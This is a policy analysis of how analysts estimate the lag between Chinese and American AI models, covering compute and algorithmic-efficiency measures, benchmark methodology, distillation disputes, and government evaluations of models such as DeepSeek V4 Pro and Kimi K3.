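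This is a long extrapolation, because the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, about a hundred thousand times fewer than a large model of 2023. The result also depends on the details of the analysis, since an earlier version of the paper, which Tadepalli cites, gave a total of 6,930.

Past algorithmic gains don't change the comparison between two developers who both use them. If both train transformers equally well, the one with a tenth of the compute still has a tenth of the effective compute. Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured trends also depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger models of the latest type shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but none when measured against an ordinary transformer.

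If the benefit of the next invention grows with compute, a developer with few chips will gain less from it and may not notice it in small tests. American analysts who assume that a Chinese developer gains as much from new methods as OpenAI does would then overestimate that developer's progress. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because their employers were planning large runs. A company that expected to stay short of chips would look for different methods and might find them.

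Small models have kept improving. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach analysed a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Every record is fully documented, which is rare in this field. Efficiency rose by a factor of about 1.6 a year from 2019 to 2026 with the data held constant, and by about 2.2 a year when better use of data is included. The contest's founder warns that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models.

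### What an error is worth in months

Effective compute is E = C × A, where C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference date. If a developer now needs a third of the compute it needed on that date for the same performance, A is 3. If E at the frontier grows by a factor of g each year, an error in C or A by a factor of f corresponds to 12 × log f / log g months of growth at the frontier.

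Suppose E grows tenfold a year, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls a conservative estimate. A 25% error in C then equals 1.2 months of growth in E, and a threefold error in A equals 5.7 months. A 70% error in China's total compute equals nearly seven months of growth in chips alone, but less than three months of growth in E, because methods are improving at the same time.

The measured growth rate is probably higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at five times a year. Combined with 2.7 times a year for algorithms, that makes E grow about 13-fold a year. A given error represents less time when E grows faster, so the two errors shrink to 1.0 and 5.1 months. With Ho's more recent guess of ten times a year for algorithms, E grows 50-fold a year and the errors shrink to 0.7 and 3.4 months.

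The reported gap between the two countries is of the same order. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). At tenfold annual growth, a threefold error in A could make a true gap of seven months look like just over one month or nearly 13.

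Epoch AI's seven-month estimate comes from test results, so an error in A does not affect it. The error matters when analysts have no model to test and must base their estimates on the rival's chips, as they must for any model the rival has not yet released.

DeepSeek's R1 shows how wrong such an estimate can be. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and speculates that o1, the OpenAI model R1 came close to on some benchmarks, took 4 × 10²⁵. At tenfold annual growth in E, an analyst who knew both figures and assumed equal methods would have put R1 a year behind o1, but it appeared within months. Distillation may explain some of the difference, and R1 was probably weaker overall than those benchmarks implied, but an analyst working from compute alone would still have underestimated it.

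### Clues about a single developer

Analysts have to rely on indirect evidence to judge one company's methods. Open weights, which seem to be the best such evidence, show a model's design and size (N) but not the amount of training text (D), which is needed to calculate the training compute. DeepSeek's R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token (word fragment). If it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula 6 × N × D gives 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and 20 trillion tokens would double that. Analysts have to rely on the developer's figure for D, so their estimates of compute and algorithmic progress depend on it too.

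A model's design may also matter less than its training data. Ho compares OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reaches a similar result by comparing the models and datasets of 2019 with those of 2025. GPT-2 learned mostly from about nine billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, whereas developers now filter scrapes of the whole internet with classifiers trained to pick out the most useful text.

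Gundlach is less convinced and thinks much of the apparent gain comes from using more text and repeating it less often. Either way, an analyst with the weights would learn little about the source of the gain.

Technical reports can fill some of these gaps, but a report on the final training run leaves out most of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more for experiments than for final runs. A low compute figure for the final run can therefore make a company seem far more efficient than it is. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, has the same effect because the usual accounting leaves out the compute that went into the other model.

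The price of a service depends on competition and hardware as well as algorithms. *The Price of Progress* controls for competition by looking only at open models, which any provider can offer, and for hardware by dividing out the fall in hardware prices. This works for averages over many models, but a single Chinese company's low price may only reflect a price war. *High stakes for nations in the great AI race* describes Chinese developers undercutting one another to survive. Speed is also ambiguous evidence, since a company can make a service faster by giving it more chips. This complicates Epoch AI's inference, from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models, that they have several times fewer weights than the models they derive from.

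People who change jobs know things that no document contains, but they know their old company's methods only as of the day they left, and at current rates of progress that knowledge goes out of date within months. The Chinese government probably learns less this way than the number of Chinese researchers in America would suggest, since most of those who go to American institutions stay there. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. Rumours spread faster than staff move, but outsiders can rarely check them.

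Some companies publish code that offers clues to their progress. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes an analysis of the software behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By mid-2026, contributors were adding very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of their working days, up from about 2% a year earlier. This suggests that AI was making OpenAI's engineers more productive, but it doesn't show how the company trains its models.

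For Chinese analysts, who have no weights to inspect and often no figure for training compute either, both C and A are guesses.

### How long methods stay secret

It is easier to give examples of AI developers publishing less than to measure the decline. Ho could not estimate progress in post-training because developers release too little data on the compute they use for it. Anthropic puts that progress at a factor of three a year, but calls the figure informal and does not explain it. In 2026 the company's researchers sorted its work on new models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. Tadepalli wanted to use the individual ratings, but Anthropic had published only the totals.

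Methods spread even when little about them is published. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers produced similar models within months, some with a fraction of the compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Knowing that something is possible helps a great deal. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading lab pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out what it did and close the gap.

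This gives a rough limit on how far one developer's methods can be ahead of another's. If rivals copy every advance within six months, the leader's A can exceed theirs by at most half a year of progress. That is a factor of 1.6 if algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, and 3.2 if they improve tenfold. A threefold error in A is quite plausible at the faster rate. A threefold lead would require about thirteen months of secrecy at the slower rate.

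According to Epoch AI, a company that knew a competitor's methods on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. The six-month lead in methods is counted only from when outsiders learn that the advance exists, so it can last twice as long if the developer first keeps the model internal for half a year.

Chinese developers publish more than American ones, so more ideas flow from China to the United States than the other way. American labs can read about DeepSeek's inventions, such as a way to reduce the memory a model needs while running, and adopt them immediately. American analysts can also use these publications to estimate how advanced Chinese methods are at a minimum, but not at a maximum.

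### Do chip shortages limit hidden progress?

If researchers need chips to discover better methods, a country with few chips can't have many secret discoveries, and an accurate chip count would limit estimates of its algorithmic progress as well as its computing power. Epoch AI makes a fairly strong case that researchers do need them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and could run far more experiments. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which had plenty of compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas that work at small scale fail at large scale, so small experiments can't fully replace large ones. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further, with a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves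 the growth of capability.

But a company short of chips arguably has more reason to try risky ideas that save compute, and loses less when a training run fails. Ho also observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Developers may be able to keep improving their data and training tasks without large experiments.

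The history of the transformer supports both views. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that its full advantage appears only in very large training runs. Yet on Epoch AI's reading of their results, it was already 26 times as efficient as the LSTM at 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. A single H100 can perform that many operations in about half a minute at its advertised speed. A poor laboratory could therefore have run that test, but it could not have known in advance which of hundreds of ideas was worth testing. A large stock of chips helps most with that search.

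Chip counts therefore seem a better guide to what a rival can do with a discovery than to whether it will make one. A Chinese developer with a tenth of an American company's compute would need methods ten times as efficient to match it. Even if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the developer's methods would have to be a full year ahead, and American companies would be trying to copy them. Epoch AI thinks that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but probably does not close it, and that copying helps both sides. Epoch AI does not rule out a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models. *The Closing Window* warns that if efficiency keeps rising, small, unmonitored clusters will eventually be enough to train dangerous models, and limits based on chip counts will then be of little use.

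AI that does research could make A rise much faster inside a company before outsiders notice. Tadepalli models a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. The loop accelerates without limit in 49% of simulations. Nearly half of the uncertainty about whether it does comes from uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress. The United States would probably benefit first, because its companies have more chips and could run more automated researchers.

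*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether outsiders could detect such an acceleration from benchmark scores. In simulated data, its method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. But when there was no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time. The method also needs scores from the newest models, so it would miss an acceleration confined to internal models.

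## Tests of a rival's released models

Once a rival releases a model, analysts can test it instead of inferring its ability from chips and methods. In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, tested V4 Pro, DeepSeek's newest model at the time, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own test results implied a gap of about two months, and when CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, it got the same score.

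### From scores to months

Percentages on different tests are hard to combine, because some tests are harder than others and not every model takes all of them. CAISI borrows a method from exam marking, item response theory, which estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulty together from the grid of right and wrong answers. Each model has one ability, θ, and each task one difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

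p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty, δ, equals its ability, θ. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference between their abilities.

CAISI fitted this formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, then rescaled the abilities so that 200 points mean threefold odds. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The difference is 2.3 steps of 200 points, so on any given task GPT-5.5 should have 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's odds. (CAISI later described the scale as tenfold odds per 400 points, which would make it about 14 times.)

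In practice, this difference can be large on harder tasks but is hardly noticeable on tasks that are easy for both models. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 98% of the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it 99.8% of the time, and testers would need hundreds of attempts to notice the difference.

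CAISI uses release dates to convert the gap in points into months. For each country, it takes the models that beat every earlier model from that country and fits a straight line through their scores over time. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines. Matching V4 Pro to a single model gives the same lag, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

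If GPT-5 scored about 800 points in August and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 the following April, the American frontier rose by about 54 points a month. At that rate, CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, equals only about two weeks of progress. But the margin covers only chance variation in the scores, not the choice of tests, which matters far more.

### Which tests count

DeepSeek's results put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both roughly two months old at the time. Opus 4.6 scored 999 on CAISI's scale, so DeepSeek's and CAISI's estimates of V4 Pro differ by about 200 points, or a factor of three in odds. CAISI's results on individual tests show where the difference comes from.

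| Test | Subject | Questions public? | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | No, though a few outsiders may have seen them | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software in another language | No | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | Yes | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | Yes | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Yes | 91% | 90% |
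| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | Yes | 72% | 74% |
| Three school competitions | Mathematics | Yes | 92–95% | 96–97% |

V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics, as DeepSeek's figures implied. It scored well below Opus 4.6 on puzzles, hacking and one of the software tests. DeepSeek's report did not include the three tests with the widest gaps.

Developers like to report tests on which their models do well. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, which is an advantage, but it still had to decide how much each one should count. It weights five fields equally. ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine that CAISI reported for V4 Pro, so one set of puzzles may have counted for as much as all the mathematics tests combined. The formula also assumes that a model has a single ability, which was clearly not true of V4 Pro. Lambert (2026), in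 *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects in general to describing the gap between models with a single figure, because it hides which capabilities the models cover.

CAISI found the same unevenness in Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. It was the best Chinese model at the time. On one mathematics test it scored 93.1%, slightly ahead of the three-month-old GPT-5. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored only 40%, compared with GPT-5's 73.5%, and was also behind Anthropic's Opus 4, which was more than five months old.

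Z.ai's GLM-5.2 followed in June 2026. The company placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, then four months old.

CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations, so the fall from eight months to six may not mean that China gained ground after V4 Pro. The 15 benchmarks behind the new figure leave out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro did badly. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro (42% against 44%).

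### When to measure the lag

Epoch AI calculated the average lag of seven months since 2023 day by day. For each date, it took the best Chinese model then available and measured how much earlier an American model had first surpassed that level. The 14-month maximum dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had overtaken o3, which OpenAI had released that April.

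Epoch AI later found that open-weight models, the best of which were Chinese, lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. A Mozilla report also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI used a lenient test, counting an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the datasets produced by resampling the scores. If an open model had to have the higher best estimate, the average would be six months. Two analysts using the same scores could therefore differ by two months, depending on which rule they chose.

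*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released an equally good model, Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. Customers had been able to use K3.1 Pro over the internet since 23 October, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), so the lag was 52 days if measured to that date.

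A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model. Suppose a Chinese developer releases a new model every four months, each two months behind on release day. Its lag will then grow from two months to six before each new release and average four. Figures like CAISI's for V4 Pro are measured close to release, while Epoch AI's averages include the time between releases.

The gap in points changes just as quickly. When K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 on its Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Six weeks later it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Some of the change could come from differences in the tests between versions of the index, but new American models are the more likely cause.

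Trends drawn through such figures can mislead badly. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend in the gap and forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. But Raschka calculated a lag of 93 days for that date.

Analysts also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart for V4 Pro, which shows a widening gap, with Artificial Analysis' index, which shows a fairly steady one. The different scales may explain part of the disagreement, because CAISI's has no upper limit, while an index that averages percentages compresses differences near the top. Even if the lag stayed at eight months, the gap on CAISI's scale would grow from 240 points to over 430 if the best models went from improving by 30 points a month to 54.

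It is also hard to compare models over the long run with any one set of tests, because models eventually get nearly everything right. SemiAnalysis therefore divides the history into eras with different tests and sets the best score in each era to 100. This works for comparing models within an era, but a five-point gap in one era may mean something different in the next.

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest in rankings based on users' preferences. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, called the gap effectively closed on one such ranking, in which people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. Most everyday questions are easy for both models, and users can't always spot a mistake in the answer to a hard one. The ranking is therefore a good guide to which models people will want to use, but a poor guide to performance on harder tasks,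 such as finding a flaw in a power station's software.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, daily average for 2023–2025 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, daily average for January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
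| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when its weights came out, 93 on 3 December 2026 |

### Public and private tests

A model's score on a public test can rise more than its ability does, because the test's questions can end up in its training data or its developer can keep adjusting it until the score goes up. Open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and Epoch AI thinks this is plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. It therefore suspects that its four-month estimate is too low.

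The two software tests in the table above fit this explanation. V4 Pro was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public test and 16 behind on PortBench, CAISI's private test. But it was also 14 points behind on the hacking test, which CAISI describes as public. Tuning therefore can't account for the whole gap, and V4 Pro probably was weaker at long practical tasks.

The relative performance of American models can vary just as much between benchmarks. In CAISI's July results, Opus 4.8 scored 87% to GPT-5.5's 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, but 61% to GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench. Many people would have attributed that pattern to tuning if a Chinese model had shown it.

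The obvious objection to PortBench is that outsiders cannot check it, because only CAISI, an American agency, can run the test on which it reports American models doing best. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did nothing to dispel that suspicion when he declared that "American AI dominates" in an announcement of an earlier DeepSeek evaluation by NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

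CAISI has fairly good answers to this. It ran V4 Pro on its own servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. The eight-month figure also does not rest on CAISI's secret test alone, since V4 Pro fell furthest behind on ARC-AGI-2, which belongs to a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation.

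One asymmetry in the July evaluation still favours the American models. CAISI ran the Chinese models itself, so their developers never saw the questions, but it used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. Unless the contracts forbid it, the two companies could keep the questions and train on them, though there is no sign that they did.

Results from a government with less at stake would help check CAISI's findings. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Kimi K3's hacking ability, but it did so jointly with CAISI, so the test is not an independent check. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

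### Distillation

A test shows what a model can do but not how it learned to do it. This matters for the dispute over distillation, which has grown since Anthropic's accusations in February. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that by October 2026 three American security agencies had joined the dispute, Anthropic had repeated its accusations, and OpenAI had published its first report on countering distillation. Only the American companies can see who has been querying their models, so outsiders cannot verify much of the evidence.

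Moonshot denies that K3's improvement came from distillation and credits original changes to the model's architecture. The commentary lists several, including a new training algorithm and new ways for the model to relate distant parts of a text. These probably couldn't be copied from another model's answers. But a model with an original design can still be trained on such answers, so Moonshot's account of the design and Anthropic's accusation could both be true.

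After Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation, Chinese developers released no major model for about two months, which many people took as an admission that they relied on it. The release of K3.1 Pro then provided something like a natural experiment. 佘 calls the model the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, and Raschka's figures partly support this. K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, despite the new defences.

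The experiment covers only one model, and Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro on answers gathered before the defences were in place, or found a way round them. Still, the result counts against the strongest version of the accusation, that Chinese progress would stop without American models to copy. It doesn't show whether copying saves Chinese developers a few weeks or half a year.

Whether a developer copied an ability or worked it out alone matters for forecasts, but not for some other decisions. A bank under attack from a model with hacking skills is in as much trouble either way. A developer that relies on copying has to wait for the leader to release a model, then collect its answers and train on them, so it can get close to the leader but not pass it. It would also fall further behind if the leader stopped releasing its best models. An official who sees a two-month lag and expects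 China to take the lead by spring may therefore be overestimating China, while one who dismisses all Chinese models as copies may be surprised by their later progress.

The clearest evidence of independent strength would be a Chinese model that can do something no released American model can. K3.1 Pro came close, scoring 65.7 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, against 66.4 for Opus 5.5. Willison noted that it beat Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a few benchmarks in Moonshot's own results, but V4 Pro's apparent two-month lag also came from its developer's own results.

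### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the lags above compare models that outsiders can use, at least in part. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI's second reason why its estimate may be too low is that the leading closed developers do not always release their best models.

CAISI's July results give some idea of how much difference this can make, because they include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had shared only with selected partners. ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, the best publicly available American model in the comparison scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Counting Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead over GLM-5.2, from 19 points to 36.

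A released model may be weaker than the version its developer has. CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. In September 2026 OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to reserve its strongest hacking capabilities for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). A Chinese analyst with an ordinary account would underestimate OpenAI's model, and an American analyst with K3.1 Pro's weights might underestimate Moonshot.

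The Chinese analyst has the harder job, because the best American model that anyone can download, Amazon's Ergo, is further behind the frontier. By Raschka's measure, it was 177 days behind the American frontier on 3 December, almost twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro. But if the accusations of distillation are true, some Chinese companies already know the released American models very well.

Neither side can test the other's internal models, which can be well ahead of its released ones. In July 2026 Anthropic described how its researchers had used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a new scheme for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography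 that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

An analyst in Beijing who had spent November testing every public American model could easily have missed this. After the announcement, the analyst would know that two American companies had reached this level, but not when, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. It isn't clear whether they have since released the models that found the weaknesses. Without dates, outsiders can't use the discovery to calculate a lag in months. Even with dates, the estimate would be rough, because such a discovery also depends on luck and on how many researchers and chips a company assigns to the problem.

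American analysts have the same difficulty with China. The companies point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and testing K3.1 Pro could not show whether a Chinese developer has found the same weaknesses with an internal model. The developer might well keep such a discovery secret.

The wait before release affects Raschka's figure too. Suppose Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 internal for six weeks, as it did with Mythos Preview, and Moonshot kept K3.1 Pro internal for two weeks. The true lag would then be 64 + 42 − 14 = 92 days instead of 64. Both waiting periods are guesses, as outsiders' estimates of them usually are.

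The companies reported the weaknesses promptly, so Washington learned of them before the public did. Beijing may have had to wait for the announcement, unless its spies found out sooner. American officials have no such source inside Moonshot or DeepSeek. Tests of released models will also reveal less about their ability to attack widely used cryptography, because Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks.

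## Surprise releases as checks on earlier estimates

A surprise release can show that earlier estimates of a rival were wrong, but measuring the error requires a written record of those estimates. For DeepSeek's R1, most of the evidence is that people were surprised. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company's progress surprised many national security officials and researchers. They had almost certainly underestimated DeepSeek, but without dated estimates nobody can say by how many months.

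Many people then overestimated R1. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, puts it roughly eight months behind the American frontier overall, although DeepSeek had matched some key features sooner. R1 looked closer at the time because people compared the $6 million DeepSeek spent on computing for one model with the entire budgets of American companies. Anyone could also try R1 in a free app that displayed the model's reasoning, which was new. The timing helped too, since DeepSeek released R1 just before a run of new American models. Within two weeks, according to thezvi, it was very clear that the American labs were still ahead.

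Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a better test, because several organisations had published estimates in the months before its release on 16 July 2026.

### What people expected before Kimi K3

Axios reported that American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute put the usual estimate at about seven months in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. The best-known official estimate was CAISI's, which in April put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind.

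By July there were newer, shorter estimates of the lag. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, dated eight days before K3 came out, gave a lag of six months. Epoch AI had put the average lag of open-weight models since January at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and models older than K3. It gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

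None of these was a forecast. CAISI measured V4 Pro as eight months behind in April, and K3 could prove CAISI wrong only if CAISI had expected the lag to stay the same. The nearest thing to a forecast is a trend line through the scores of earlier Chinese models.

### The first week

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot said that K3's overall performance still trailed that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, K3 was ahead of Fable 5 on 12 and ahead of Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Those benchmarks did not cover hacking, long documents or serious mathematics.

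K3 did very well in the first outside rankings. The Decoder reported that it scored 1,679 for building web pages on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, while Fable 5 scored 1,631. No Chinese model had led that ranking before. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 48-point lead means people would choose K3's page over Fable 5's about 57% of the time.

Axios said America's commanding lead in advanced AI was "gone", though it added that newer American models could restore some of it. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI" that Kimi K3 had overturned the common view that China lagged by six to eight months, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Analysts told Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, that the gap could narrow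 to "weeks". Google's shares fell 4.4% in a day.

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *China's 'open source' AI isn't a gift* contrasted CAISI's April estimate of an eight-month gap with K3's first place in six of seven Arena categories less than three months later. These are different measures, since CAISI's figure came mostly from tests with right answers, while Arena records what people prefer. Showing that the gap had closed would require comparing K3 and V4 Pro on the same test.

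K3 did much worse on hard problems that have definite right answers. It scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models scored close to 90%.

### The joint hacking assessment

On 23 July the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published results from two hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first was ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser flaws that CAISI had also used to test GLM-5.2. For each flaw, a model can earn credit for up to 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to making the browser run any code the attacker chooses. K3 earned 32% of the credit and GLM-5.2 earned 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

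K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models averaged 20. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a model with even a 7% chance on each flaw would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

The other test, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once about 15% of the time. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half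 the work.

The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. K3's completed attack therefore shows that it can break into a small, badly protected network once someone gives it access, but not how it would do against a well-defended one. The testers could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. As in CAISI's own evaluations, they switched off some of the American models' safeguards.

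The American lead on ExploitBench was larger after K3's release than before it. In CAISI's report of 8 July, Mythos Preview was 36 points ahead of GLM-5.2. Two weeks later, the leading American models were 44 points ahead of K3. The two results are not exactly comparable, because GLM-5.2 scored three points higher the second time. But K3 also scored well below the 57% that CAISI had reported for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced 100 days before K3's release.

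Hacking may be a particular weakness of K3, possibly because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's models, which refuse most requests for help with attacks. The 44-point gap is therefore a poor guide to the overall American lead, but it does show that the United States was still ahead in one of the areas that matter most to governments.

In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for hacking, Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, trailed the closed models by six to seven months. AISI's estimate of four to seven months, made before K3's release, was still about right three months after it.

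### Was there an overcorrection?

Estimates of K3's overall lag range from five weeks to six months, mainly because they use different indexes.

| Source | Basis | K3's lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index, trend lines | 2.9 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis index, up to the release of K3's weights | 3.1 |
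| scaling01 | Epoch AI's index (preliminary), nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01 | Epoch AI's index (preliminary), trend lines | 6.1 |
| thezvi | Personal judgment | 6, and at least 4 |

Judging by the first row alone, a lag of weeks is a fair estimate. But scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to performance on difficult tests. K3's results in mathematics and hacking also suggest a lag of months, so Epoch AI's index looks like the better guide to what a government would want to know.

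If the true lag was about five months by the time of K3, CAISI's April estimate of eight months was three months too long, and its July estimate was only one month too long. An estimate of "weeks", taken as six weeks, was about three and a half months too short. People who still believed in eight months had underestimated China, and those who declared the lead gone then overestimated it by slightly more. The Artificial Analysis trend lines instead imply a lag of about three months, which would make the eight-month estimate wrong by five months and "weeks" wrong by only about one and a half.

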